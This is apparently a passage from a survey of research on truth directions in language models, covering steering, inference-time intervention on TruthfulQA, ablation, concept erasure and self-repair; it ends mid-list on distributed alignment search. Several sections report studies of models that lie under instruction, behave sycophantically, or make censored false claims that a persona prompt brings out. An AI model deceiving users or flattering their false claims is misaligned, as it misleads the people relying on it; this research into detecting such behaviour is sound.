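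Marks and Tegmark suggested that the likely-text direction was effective because of the choice of test statements. For the Spanish translations, truth and the log probability of the text have a correlation of .95, so the model might be using probability to answer, and raising it would then produce more TRUE answers. They offered this explanation tentatively and still listed the direction's effectiveness among the questions they could not answer.

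Steering on negated translations would test this explanation, because truth and probability correlate at −.89 in those statements. If the explanation is right, the likely-text direction should have no effect on them or the opposite effect, while a truth direction should still work. The published steering results cover only the plain translations, so an NIE of .70 or even .85 does not rule out that a direction works partly by making a statement seem more probable.

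The scores on true statements give some evidence that the truth-trained directions capture more than how probable a text is. Subtracting the likely-text direction scored .54 in the 13B model and .27 in the 70B model, while subtracting the difference-in-means direction trained on cities and negations scored .97 and .95.

### Truth and common belief

Some of the available statements distinguish truth from text probability, but none distinguish truth from common belief, because the facts are all uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark named "commonly believed" and "verifiable" as properties their data could not distinguish from truth, and an appendix adds belief by educated people to that list.

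This limitation affects the steering results as much as the probes. If a model has separate features for truth and for what educated people believe, the difference in means contains both, so adding it changes both. The NIE would be just as high if the answer depended only on the belief feature.

There is some evidence against a crude version of this worry, that the truth direction simply tracks what some group once believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes of the same type on models that play characters from earlier eras. A separate probe, trained to distinguish falsehoods that people of the era believed from other falsehoods, was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. But the paper concedes that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and the result does not show whether they track what informed people believe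 today.

### Replications on newer models

Bayat Makou and colleagues closely reproduced the original results. For LLaMA-2-13B and difference in means trained on cities and negations, they obtained NIEs of .88 on false statements and .98 on true ones, compared with .85 and .97 in the original.

Difference-in-means directions also steer newer models. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, reversed almost all the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and SmolLM3 on most of their datasets. In Qwen3-4B, the share reversed ranged from 11 to 100 percent. They reported the layer and dose that reversed the most answers in each case, so their results show a direction's best-case effect. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, flipped nearly all yes-or-no answers in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models using directions trained for their effect on the answers.

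*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model's truth direction was very similar before and after, and the direction from the original model also steered the assistant effectively. The direction therefore seems to arise mostly from learning to predict text. This doesn't settle what it represents, because knowing what people believe helps a model predict text, as does knowing facts.

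Marks and Tegmark did not report a comparison with a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports one from a test on 617 new questions. Going from the most negative to the most positive dose of a learned correctness direction changed the results by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The learned direction had a specific effect of at least 4 points in all six models tested.

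The advantage of difference in means over a good classifier also survives a stricter comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ the covariance within the classes and I the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for classification, and a very large one gives the difference in means. For every direction, they set the dose so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. This removes the worry that the logistic regression vector fails only because it is shorter. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best classifier increased the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in means did. For positive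 and negative sentiment, though, the best classifier steered about as well.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking. Across 16 models and three datasets, difference in means had the weakest effect of four methods, at 0.155, compared with 0.439 for their own method. Their measure is also abbreviated NIE, but it is a "normalized interaction effect", not a share of the gap between true and false statements. They steered the model partway through a sentence, such as after "The city of Riga is in", and measured whether this changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one.

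The difference-in-means direction came from the last token of complete statements, so it may not suit an unfinished statement, which has no truth value yet. This can't fully explain the result, because two other methods also trained on the last token and scored 0.334 and 0.411. However, the measure takes the absolute value of the effect, so a direction that made correct endings less likely could also score well. The result shows that the ranking of methods depends on the task, but it doesn't overturn the finding about labeling complete statements.

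A direction that works across topics does not necessarily steer a model better. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most domain-specific directions shifted the log probabilities of an 8B Llama model's answers slightly the expected way, by 0.05 on average, but the general direction shifted them the wrong way by 0.07.

The NIE also measures only how a model labels a text, which may differ from what it writes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) applied the same measure to deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high stakes, difference in means again changed the model's labels more than logistic regression did. On conversations unlike the training data, adding the high-stakes direction at twice the standard strength gave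 an NIE of 1.34, but the steered model's replies scored only 2.38 out of 10 for the behavior, compared with 1.67 without steering.

For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. On arithmetic questions, adding the difference-in-means direction at the standard dose gave an NIE of −0.92, so the model became less likely to label a reply sycophantic. Yet the sycophancy score of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, and the replies became less coherent. Another language model scored the replies, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check its scores against human ratings.

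## Steering open-ended answers with inference-time intervention

Labeling a statement TRUE or FALSE is a narrow task, and Bajwa and Poesio's results show that steering can change a model's labels without a corresponding change in what it writes. A harder test is to steer a model while it answers questions in its own words. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and two assistants derived from it. In one of the assistants, steering doubled the share of answers that were both true and informative. This is evidence against the idea that the steering directions track popular belief, but it doesn't show whether they track truth or what an informed person would say. Some of the gain may also come from more cautious answers or a different style.

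### Shifting selected attention heads

The attention term in each layer of a transformer is a sum over several attention heads. Each head computes its own weighting of the tokens so far and uses it to bring information from them to the current position. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 heads in total. Head i produces a vector zᵢ of 128 numbers, and a matrix Qᵢ converts this into an addition to the residual stream:

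Attn_ℓ = Σᵢ Qᵢzᵢ

Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes zᵢ in a small number of heads:

1. Join each question to one of its reference answers, which may be true or false. Run the model on the text and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe on each head and measure its accuracy on pairs left out of training.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. Choose a direction θᵢ of length 1 for each of these heads, and measure σᵢ, the standard deviation of the head's output along it.
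5. While the model writes an answer, add ασᵢθᵢ to the output of each chosen head at every new token.

The attention term then becomes

Attn_ℓ = Σᵢ Qᵢ(zᵢ + ασᵢθᵢ)

where the added part is zero for all the other heads. Many heads had probes no better than chance, while the best one classified 83.3 percent of the held-out pairs correctly. After trying a range of values, Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15.

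Scaling by σᵢ lets the same intervention strength work for heads whose outputs differ in size. A shift of 15 standard deviations moves a head's output by 3 if σᵢ is 0.2. Because 15 standard deviations is far outside the output's usual range, the shift may activate normally silent pathways, as discussed earlier. The intervention affects fewer than 5 percent of the heads, which limits the disturbance to the model.

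### Truthful answers and informative answers

The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark designed to elicit popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a supporting source. The standard is literal truth about the world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though it is true according to astrology.

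An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, but only 21 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a human participant with internet access, the figures were 94 and 87 percent.

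Li and colleagues multiplied the truthful share by the informative share to get their main score. These are their results in percent, with the informative share worked out from the other two columns:

| Model | True × informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 |
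| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. Alpaca's share of truthful answers doubled while nearly all its answers remained informative, so uninformative replies like "no comment" can explain almost none of its gain. Such replies could explain more of the gain in the other two models. In LLaMA-7B, the share of uninformative answers rose by about 8 points, which could account for nearly half the 17.5-point gain in truthfulness. In Vicuna, it rose by about 9 points, while truthfulness rose by 33.

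As the intervention strength α increased, LLaMA's answers became more truthful but less informative, so the product of the two scores rose at first and then fell. The prompt made this trade-off more likely because it included "I have no comment" as a suggested reply.

Steering changed the model's ranking of ready-made answers much less than it changed the answers the model wrote. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which checks whether the best true answer gets the highest probability, LLaMA-7B's score rose only from 25.7 to 25.9 percent, while Alpaca and Vicuna gained 4 to 6 points. If steering had simply made true statements more probable, scores on the two versions would probably have risen more evenly.

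### Directions and labels

Li and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing θᵢ in LLaMA-7B, using the best dose for each:

| Direction | α | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
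| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text. Difference in means was by far the most effective, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probably for the same geometric reason. It also changed these predictions more than four times as much as the probe weights did, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger intervention. That can't be the whole explanation, because difference in means still did better on TruthfulQA when Sadeghi and Becker equalized this kind of change in newer models.

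The random direction barely changed the score, which makes it unlikely that any disturbance of these heads would produce more truthful answers.

ITI needs few labels. For the LLaMA-7B result, Li and colleagues used 5 percent of the questions, or about 40. Each question had roughly seven reference answers, which gave about 300 labeled pairs. Adding more questions soon stopped helping. Classification can need even fewer labels. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that 25 labeled examples were enough to reach 90 percent of the full-data score in GPT-2.

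However, the same few examples worked better as a prompt. Placing correctly answered questions before each new one gave LLaMA-7B a combined score of 49.5 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for ITI, and using both methods together gave 51.4 percent. A model can therefore produce more true answers by continuing a pattern of careful ones. Steering may work in a similar way, by making the model write more like someone who gives careful answers.

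### What better answers on TruthfulQA rule out

The false answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, so it separates truth from popular belief, unlike the simple statements about cities and numbers. If the ITI directions tracked popular belief, adding them should have produced more misconceptions, but it produced fewer.

The result is also evidence that the direction does more than make text seem more probable, which was a serious worry about the Spanish translations. Lin and colleagues chose the questions to elicit falsehoods that are probable given the text models learn from. In support of this, they found that larger models, which predict text better, were usually less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller, although larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of the same form.

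The scores can't distinguish a truth feature from one that represents what an informed person would believe. Lin and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves and compared their standard of truth to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. When an outside validator chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, the validator disagreed with them on only 7 percent, and the human participant scored 94 percent. A model that answered with whatever a careful person would conclude after two minutes of research would do almost perfectly, so a feature that simulates such a person could produce the entire gain. The labels used to find the directions have the same limitation.

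### Caution and style

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that makes models more cautious, so that they decline questions they could answer. Adding it made four of five models abstain without attempting an answer in 83 to 97 percent of valid responses, compared with 1 to 6 percent for random directions.

In the fifth model, Qwen 3.5, by contrast, most abstentions also contained an attempted answer, and 173 of these 180 mixed responses rejected the question's premise. On TruthfulQA, the right response to a question about a myth is often to deny the myth, so a direction that made a model more likely to reject premises could raise both its truthfulness and its informativeness without tracking whether any particular premise was false. The informativeness score penalizes empty answers but would not detect this general tendency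 to reject premises.

The true and false reference answers also differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy. Negation contributed most. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. The test used the benchmark's newer two-choice version, whose creators had tried to match the answers in format and length where possible (*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*).

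A difference-in-means direction fitted to these answers probably contains some negation and hedging. Adding it would then make the model more likely to say "no" and to qualify its claims, which is often right on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation is more than a matter of wording here, since the correct answer often denies a misconception. But a truth feature should also work where the true answer is a plain assertion.

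To test reliance on style, they collected questions whose false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA got only 26.7 percent of these right. Training it on a subset of 476 pairs, chosen so that style barely predicted truth, raised this to 45 percent. Directions fitted to such a subset would be better candidates for a truth feature.

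Evidence from other datasets is mixed. When Li and colleagues used their TruthfulQA directions to steer LLaMA-7B on three general-knowledge tests, its accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from about 36 to 40 on MMLU. These gains are modest, but it is not obvious that a preference for denying myths would produce them.

By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly at classifying answers in three other datasets, scoring 0.39 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rate false answers as more correct than true ones. Style may be partly responsible, since HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. But length can't fully explain the poor scores, because it hardly predicted truth on TruthfulQA, where the probes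 were trained.

### Truthfulness steering on newer models

Steering still improves the open-ended answers of some newer models. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a method that adjusts the intervention as the model runs raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17 percent, while over 96 percent of its answers remained informative. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also found higher combined scores in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with little change on tests of general ability, but this second study used only 81 TruthfulQA questions in total for fitting and evaluation.

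These scores are hard to compare with those of Li and colleagues. *Steering off Course* (2025) notes that OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models that originally judged the answers, so later researchers have had to use other judges.

One weakness of ITI is that it steers every answer with the same strength. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this can spoil answers that were already correct, and its own method did better on TruthfulQA by intervening only when a probe indicated a problem. Although selective intervention is more useful for steering, it is a less informative causal test, because the probe's decision about when to intervene may account for part of the gain.

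Steering's advantage over prompting has not held up well. Kurzeja and a colleague trained steering vectors that raised the TruthfulQA scores of Google's Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10 percent. With an updated version of the models, prompting worked much better and the vectors no longer beat it. They called the result largely negative and said TruthfulQA might not measure truthfulness at all.

Steering against falsehoods can also change unrelated behavior. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models. Attempts to reduce unsupported factual claims had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B and the Qwen models, but two methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly half. Steering against answers that contradicted a supplied text shifted political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. These side effects suggest that the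 steering directions encode more than factual accuracy.

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the true answer, or because training taught it not to give the true answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy from honesty, and reports that interventions on a model's activations can improve honesty. TruthfulQA scores combine the two, so a higher score does not show that the model already represented its original answer as false.

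*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied a case with good evidence of such knowledge. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. On 90 such questions, the most reliable ways to get true answers were giving the model examples of truthful answers, training it on unrelated honest responses, and having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format. Steering along a difference-in-means direction was less reliable, even after tuning the layer and dose.

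The plain-text method worked especially well when the text ended by introducing a reply from an "Unbiased AI". The model then gave more of the true facts and often presented the false claims as what a censored model would say. Changing the character was therefore enough to bring out true answers without intervening on a truth feature.

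## Removing a truth direction to see whether the model needs it

Steering a model along a direction can change its answers, but so can changing the prompt. Neither result shows that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. Ablation tests this more directly. Researchers remove the information along the direction and check whether the model's answers change.

### Setting a component to zero or to its average

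Let u be the candidate direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest ablation replaces the residual-stream vector h with

h − (h·u)u

This sets the value along u to zero and leaves the perpendicular components alone. A variant, which Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used, sets the value to an average m instead:

h − ((h·u) − m)u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a false statement has h = (2, 1, 3), so its value along u is 2. If this is typical of false statements and true ones average 6, the mean m is 4. Zeroing gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), and averaging gives (3.2, 2.6, 3). Both methods give every statement the same value along u, so later layers can't use it to tell true from false. But zero is below the usual value for a false statement, so zeroing may also push the model toward FALSE, while the average is midway between the two groups and favors neither answer.

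Steering tests whether a change along u is sufficient to change the model's answer, while ablation tests whether the information along u is necessary for the model to answer as it does. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two directions both carry a statement's truth value, and either is enough to produce TRUE. Adding one of them changes the answer, but removing one changes little because the other remains. A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, it might encode that the prompt calls for a verdict. Removing it would ruin the answers, but adding more of it would not turn FALSE into TRUE.

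Ablation can produce the same illusion as patching. In the earlier toy network, a component that normally has no effect on the output has the activation (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. Removing the diagonal direction changes these activations to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which makes both scores 0. The network's output then no longer distinguishes the statements, even though deleting the whole component would leave its answers unchanged. So a successful ablation, like a successful swap, needs to be compared with an intervention on the whole component.

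The choice of layers to ablate also matters, because later layers can write the removed information back. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits a direction for derailed responses at layer 40 and removes it from all 80 layers of a model. This reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other.

Armstrong compared narrow and broad ablation in a study of how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question shifts its answer to the next. Removing a shared "commitment" direction at one token and one layer left between 16 and 88 percent of the effect. Removing it at every token across a band of layers left at most 17 percent in any of 22 models.

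As a side effect, the broad version multiplied Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 15. When the ablation skipped the first token, perplexity rose by only 10 percent. Even then, the ablation changed about a third of Qwen3-4B's answers when each question was asked in a separate conversation, apparently because the direction also carried some of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. A truth direction fitted to statements that a model labels TRUE or FALSE could easily contain a similar tendency.

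### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the removal test for decodable information in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at that task. They tested this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any removal, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time.

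| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so that information mattered to the model. Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. This supports the argument that probe accuracy can't identify the truth feature a model uses.

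However, the result for phrases depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these runs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the directions that encode the start of a phrase lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for removing random directions.

The method's main weakness is that removing many directions also destroys other information. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 entries, and removing that many destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. The researchers also gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the removal for grammatical relations had taken out other information as well.

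### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Removing hundreds of directions is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For truth, an ablation meets this condition exactly when it removes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements.

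The invented example that compared steering directions earlier also shows why a probe's direction is a poor choice for ablation. In that example, the activation was (t + f, f), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature. Logistic regression found the direction (1, −1), and the difference in means pointed along (1, 0).

| What is removed | What remains | Can a linear probe still detect truth? |
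|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression direction | (f + t/2, f + t/2) | Yes, partly |
| Difference-in-means direction | (0, f) | No |
| Truth, by the LEACE formula | (f, f) | No |

Removing the best classifier's direction leaves half of t in each entry, where a new probe can find it. Removing the difference in means eliminates t but also deletes f from the first entry. LEACE eliminates t and keeps f in both entries. With two classes, its general formula reduces to

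h − [Δμ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (Δμ·Σ⁻¹Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the average activation, Δμ the difference in means and Σ the covariance of all the activations. The fraction measures truth with the corrected direction that classifies well, and the formula then subtracts the result along the difference in means. Of all the linear edits that make truth undetectable to linear probes, this one changes the activations least on average.

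The theorem helps explain a puzzling pair of results in *The Confidence Manifold*. Removing one direction, trained to erase as much as possible, reduced the detection of correct answers to chance in all five models. In Llama-3B, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.48. But after 32 rounds of removing a probe direction, the score was still 0.73. Each round may have removed a direction that classified well but left part of the difference in means behind, so the surviving signal need not mean that the model stores dozens of separate copies.

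Removing too much can change the conclusion about a model. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech test on BERT one layer at a time. The older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech with LEACE at every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while a cruder method raised it to 3.24. Someone using only the cruder method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

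A removal test therefore has to remove the property completely and leave everything else intact, and these requirements can conflict. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) counts a removal as complete when a probe finds every value of the property equally likely afterward. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful interventions may do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behavior hard to attribute to the property.

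Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple scientific statements were true, and used a variant of LEACE to erase linear information about truth from five layers at a time. The erasure noticeably changed accuracy for only a few groups of layers, mainly 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. This suggests that the model processes truth there, but the erasure covered only the last 15 tokens, so attention could still bring in information from earlier ones. The variant also used the correct label of each test statement to decide how to edit the activations, which an ordinary ablation does not.

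At a finer scale, *Truth Neurons* (2025) reports that setting selected neurons to zero significantly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in every model tested.

LEACE removes only what a linear probe can read, so a model might still use truth in a nonlinear form. Information that probes barely detect can also affect a model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a small vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes could not accurately read the total count from the positions of single objects, but swapping the activation at one such position could change the model's count from one to two.

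### Features a truth probe reads and features the answer depends on

A truth direction may be a mixture of features, only some of which affect the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality* by splitting up a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, even though the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly.

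They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of learned directions, of which only a few are active at a time:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. The autoencoder had 16,384 features and approximated the activations at layer 20 fairly well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. If w is the probe's direction, feature i adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's reading.

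The researchers ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. This overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but most of the features closest to the probe are not among the features the answer is most sensitive to.

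They then ablated sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from garbled output.

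Other tests gave smaller effects for the shared features. In five repeated runs with 23 features in each set, the effects averaged 10.5 percent for shared features, 5.9 percent for probe-only ones and 1.0 percent for random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 percent. The effect peaked at 31 percent when they removed 96 shared features. It fell to 10 percent when they removed all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

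Other ways of choosing 16 features show why alignment with the probe is a poor guide:

| What is removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features contributing most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
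| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A feature can align closely with the probe but be almost inactive, so removing it does little. Choosing features by both alignment and activity nearly tripled the number of answers that flipped. The study's title therefore overstates the gap somewhat. The features that contributed most to the probe's reading did affect the answers, and removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1 percent of them.

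In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features did not make the model more honest. It changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. The imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered True to 710 of the statements, which left few False answers to flip. But True answers also flipped at a higher rate, about 12 percent compared with 4 percent of False answers. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features provide evidence for answering True, so removing them pushes the model toward False.

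Every flip changes whether an answer is correct, so the drop in accuracy means that about 74 of the 90 flips spoiled a correct answer and 16 corrected a wrong one. At least 70 of the 86 changes to False must therefore have been on true statements, even though fewer than half of the model's True answers were about true statements. The features may carry information about truth, rather than supporting the word "True" equally on every statement. But the model, which was told to answer incorrectly, may have been less confident when it called a true statement true, and a uniform push toward False would then have flipped those answers first.

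The study covers one layer of one model, under deceptive instructions. Its shared features were also selected partly for their influence on the choice between "True" and "False", so their effect on that choice can't establish that they represent truth.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing the whole probe direction left about 82 percent of Gemma's answers unchanged. The model might mostly not need the direction, but other parts of the model may also have compensated for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this happening in models recalling facts, where later layers partly compensated for an ablated one.

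Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing how much an attention head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another. Possibly 30 percent of it came from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

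Compensation by other components can almost completely hide the importance of the one removed. GPT-2 small relies heavily on three attention heads when it chooses which of two names completes a sentence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changed the score gap between the names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the three together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

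Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main components first, then measure how much more important each remaining component becomes. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

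Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on in response to damage. They studied true-or-false questions in four models, including the Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues used. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Many later components counteracted these core neurons' effect even in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the core signal, this counteraction weakens too, which looks like repair.

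To test this, they varied the core signal instead of just deleting it. They defined a dose λ that is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the paired statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 halfway between. An ordinary ablation also sets a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. In the example with averages of 6 and 2, zeroing the neuron gives a typical true statement a dose of −2, which reverses and doubles the signal, and a typical false statement a dose of 2, which doubles it. Setting the neuron to the average of 4 gives both a dose of 0.

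If a backup switches on only when the core signal fails, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much the later component supports the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength and sign of the connection. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative γ. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions well at two intermediate doses. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation examined.

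The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Suppose a component has own = 1 and γ = −1. It contributes 0 in the intact model, where λ = 1, so it looks dormant. At λ = 0 it contributes 1 and looks like a backup that has switched on, although its contribution followed the same straight line throughout. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit the line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism, and the evidence from true-or-false questions covers only components that the researchers chose for their links to words about truth and falsity.

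On either account, a small effect from ablating one truth direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Removing two candidate directions together can reveal redundancy if the joint effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Varying how much of a direction is removed can reveal a counterweight, because the counterweight's contribution changes along with the signal it opposes. Removing many directions at once is less informative, because it causes the same collateral damage that made the result for grammatical relations in BERT so hard to interpret.

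## Training a direction for its effect on the model

Most of the candidate directions described so far came from labels. Researchers fitted a probe or subtracted two averages, then measured what the direction did to the model. This procedure can miss a direction the model relies on, because the features closest to a probe are often not the ones that most affect the answer, as Tiwari and colleagues found in Gemma. Researchers can instead train a direction for its effect. They start with an arbitrary direction, intervene along it, measure how the output changes, and adjust the direction until the output changes as intended. This training can find directions with very large effects, but it also makes a large effect weaker evidence that a direction represents truth, because training would favor a direction with a large effect even if it represented only the answer.

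### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method behind several of the experiments above, distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, written as a small program with one or more intermediate variables. For truth, the simplest program has a single variable: decide whether the statement is true, then answer TRUE or FALSE accordingly. DAS searches for a part of the activations that plays the role of this variable:

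1. Choose two inputs, a base such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a source such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan".
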